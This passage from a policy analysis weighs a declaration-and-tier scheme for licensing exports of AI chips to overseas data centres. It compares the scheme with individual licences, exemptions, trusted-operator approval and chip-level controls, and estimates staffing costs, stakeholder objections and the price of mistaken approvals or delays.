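| 500, 300, 150, 50 | 7,700 | 13,780 | 8.6 |
| 200, 300, 350, 150 | 17,400 | 23,480 | 14.7 |
| Individual licences for all | 31,500 | 37,580 | 23.5 |

Moving from the second row to the first would require about two fewer officials. The 2027 request works out at roughly $418,000 per position, including overheads, so the saving is about $900,000 a year. But an official would no longer review 100 sites before the chips arrived, and one site can hold $200 million of servers. Saving officials' time is therefore a poor reason to move sites into lower tiers, though sparing honest operators the wait is a better one.

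The calculation keeps the number of audits constant even when more sites fall into tier 1, because audits are the authority's only close look at most of those sites.

Money may not be the tightest limit, either, because firms told CSIS that BIS lacks staff who understand semiconductors.

### The alternatives compared

The staff figures in this table come from the example above, and the last column assumes that 20 of the 1,000 declarations are false.

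| Option | Wait for an honest operator | Officials | What officials learn | False cases let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licences for all | 62 days on average in 2025, often longer for chips | About 24 | A lot about each sale, less about later changes | Up to 6 |
| Open exemption | None | Almost none | What is on the customs filing | All 20 |
| Approval of trusted operators | Months of vetting, then none | About 20 | A lot about a few companies | Unknown |
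| Controls built into chips | None, once chips have them | Few, plus the cost of running the system | Where a chip is, or whether its licence is current | Most false statements about use |
| Declarations and tiers | None for most; up to 30 days in tier 3 | About 9 | Comparable answers from every site | About 6 |

The automatic check misses six false declarations in both the first option and the last, but an official reading all 1,000 might notice some of the six. The main drawback of the scheme's speed is that a competent liar would choose answers that lead to tier 1 or 2, where nobody reads the form before the chips leave.

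Approving trusted operators saves less staff time than it seems to. If ten companies ran 300 of 1,000 sites, and vetting took 400 hours per company, the authority would spend 4,000 hours on vetting and still have to license the other 700 sites one at a time. It would also learn little about what a trusted company's customers were doing unless it still asked the questions on the Johor form.

Controls built into the chips are the best complement to the scheme because they can detect diversion that document checks miss, though they can't detect an inaccurate description of a tenant.

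### Who gains and who objects

Chip makers and cloud companies would gain most from shorter waits. In the CSIS survey, 54% of firms had lost business or contracts because of licensing delays. Meghan Harris, who served on the National Security Council in the first Trump administration, told Marine Link that "delays and unpredictability put us at an unnecessary disadvantage". The same complaint appears in a bill before the U.S. Congress. These companies could still fairly object that they would be exchanging one long wait for years of reports and renewals. They could also worry about honest mistakes on the form, since *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that BIS is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry.

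Official paperwork estimates are not much help in judging the burden. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the 100 extra applications under the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to take 28.3 hours a year. That is 17 minutes each, but the same notice lists 29.7 minutes per application.

Small operators would pay more per chip in fixed costs. Suppose the declaration and reports take 200 hours of staff time at $100 an hour and the yearly security audit costs $50,000. That $70,000 comes to $17 per chip in Johor but $92 per chip for an operator with 758 chips. Even $92 is only about 0.2% of the server price per chip, so it shouldn't put a viable operator out of business. The present system also puts small firms at a disadvantage. Some exporters told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to learn the status of an application. Published conditions would make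 such connections less useful.

Security analysts have reason to dislike any permission granted before a check. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule and said that the most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Many of his allies would see a general authorisation as a new loophole. However, most individual licences are also granted before a check. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, but only 54 took place before a licence decision, or about one for every 565 applications. A licence also does not guarantee a strict review. By BIS's count, the previous administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, and the present one granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025.

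Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would close BIS's resource gap, so they favour accredited private auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The authority could assign the auditors itself and charge operators a fixed fee.

Importing countries object for reasons of sovereignty as well as cost. Malaysia's prime minister has rejected limits on investors from outside the US. Two Singaporean ministries were more guarded, saying only that they were studying the new measures, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warned that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. A declaration filed in Washington would add another grievance, because a foreign government would hold a list of who uses a country's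 computers and for what. Filing with the importing country's own authorities would avoid this, provided the US trusted them to pass on what mattered.

These countries could also benefit from published conditions, which would apply to every country in the same position. Tom's Hardware reports that licences for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia came with a demand for matching investment in the US, so officials had to negotiate each case. Some American officials might resist publishing conditions because the government would then have less to bargain with.

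### Whether strict forms help Chinese chip makers

Some critics argue that licensing delays don't keep technology from China and only shift sales to other suppliers. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) relies on the US-China Business Council survey, in which 82% of firms with delayed licences said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. In the CSIS survey, 88% of firms said foreign competitors made comparable products, and China was the country they named most often.

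This is decent evidence about export licences in general but weak on AI chips. The firms sell many kinds of goods, "non-American" includes European and Japanese suppliers, and the companies that responded want faster licences. Neither figure counts customers who gave up on an Nvidia chip and bought a Chinese one.

Chinese buyers' behaviour in 2026 mostly points the other way, suggesting that they can't easily replace Nvidia's chips. They ordered H200s while the approvals were stuck, despite the certifications and laboratory tests, and shipments had begun by the time of a House hearing on 14 July, according to Legis1. Chinese AI companies also rent Nvidia chips in Johor, and prosecutors allege that smugglers built thousands of replica servers.

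A Chinese company can still buy Nvidia chips where it can get them and domestic ones for the rest. A long delay may also persuade it to rewrite its software for domestic chips, giving it less reason to return to Nvidia. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against a six-month wait than against a form. It would also be stronger if Chinese makers could supply enough good chips to customers in Malaysia, because the tenants that the strict tiers are meant to control would probably be the first to switch.

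### Mistakes and the default tier

If the authority wrongly delays a shipment, it can release the chips a month later. The operator loses some income and perhaps a customer. In the CSIS survey, 62% of firms said delays had damaged relationships with existing customers. If the authority wrongly approves a tenant, it can stop the rental but can't recall a model that the tenant has already copied. If the chips reach a weapons programme in another country, the authority can try to block repairs, but it will almost certainly not get the chips back.

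A rough calculation shows how much this should matter. A 30-day review in Johor postpones about $5.9 million of income. Treating all of that as lost, the review is worthwhile if the harm it might prevent is greater than

cost of the delay ÷ (chance that the declaration is false × chance that the review finds out)

In the earlier example, a flagged declaration has a 12.5% chance of being false. If a review would catch 70% of false declarations, reviewing a flagged one is worthwhile if the harm it could prevent exceeds about $67 million. An unflagged declaration has about a 0.7% chance of being false, which raises the threshold to about $1.2 billion. Nobody can confidently price the harm from 4,096 chips in the wrong hands, but $67 million is a low threshold, since the servers alone cost three times as much. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the harm would exceed $1.2 billion.

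Making every site wait is therefore hard to justify, but so is defaulting to tier 1, where the illustrative table puts any deployment that meets none of its conditions. A front company set up last month could get into tier 1 by lying convincingly. A new operator's first declaration should go into tier 3 unless its answers put it in tier 4. If 100 of the 800 sites in tiers 1 and 2 belonged to new operators each year, this would add at most 1,900 hours of work a year, or about one more official.

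The authority could also shorten the wait by releasing the chips in stages. In Johor, the operator could receive a tenth of its order, about 410 chips, after a quick check of names, and the rest once an official had finished the review and an inspector had seen the first batch running. If the operator had lied, about $20 million of servers would then be at risk instead of $200 million.

Chips already in use should be left running by default, because switching off a hospital's computers by mistake may do harm that cannot be undone.
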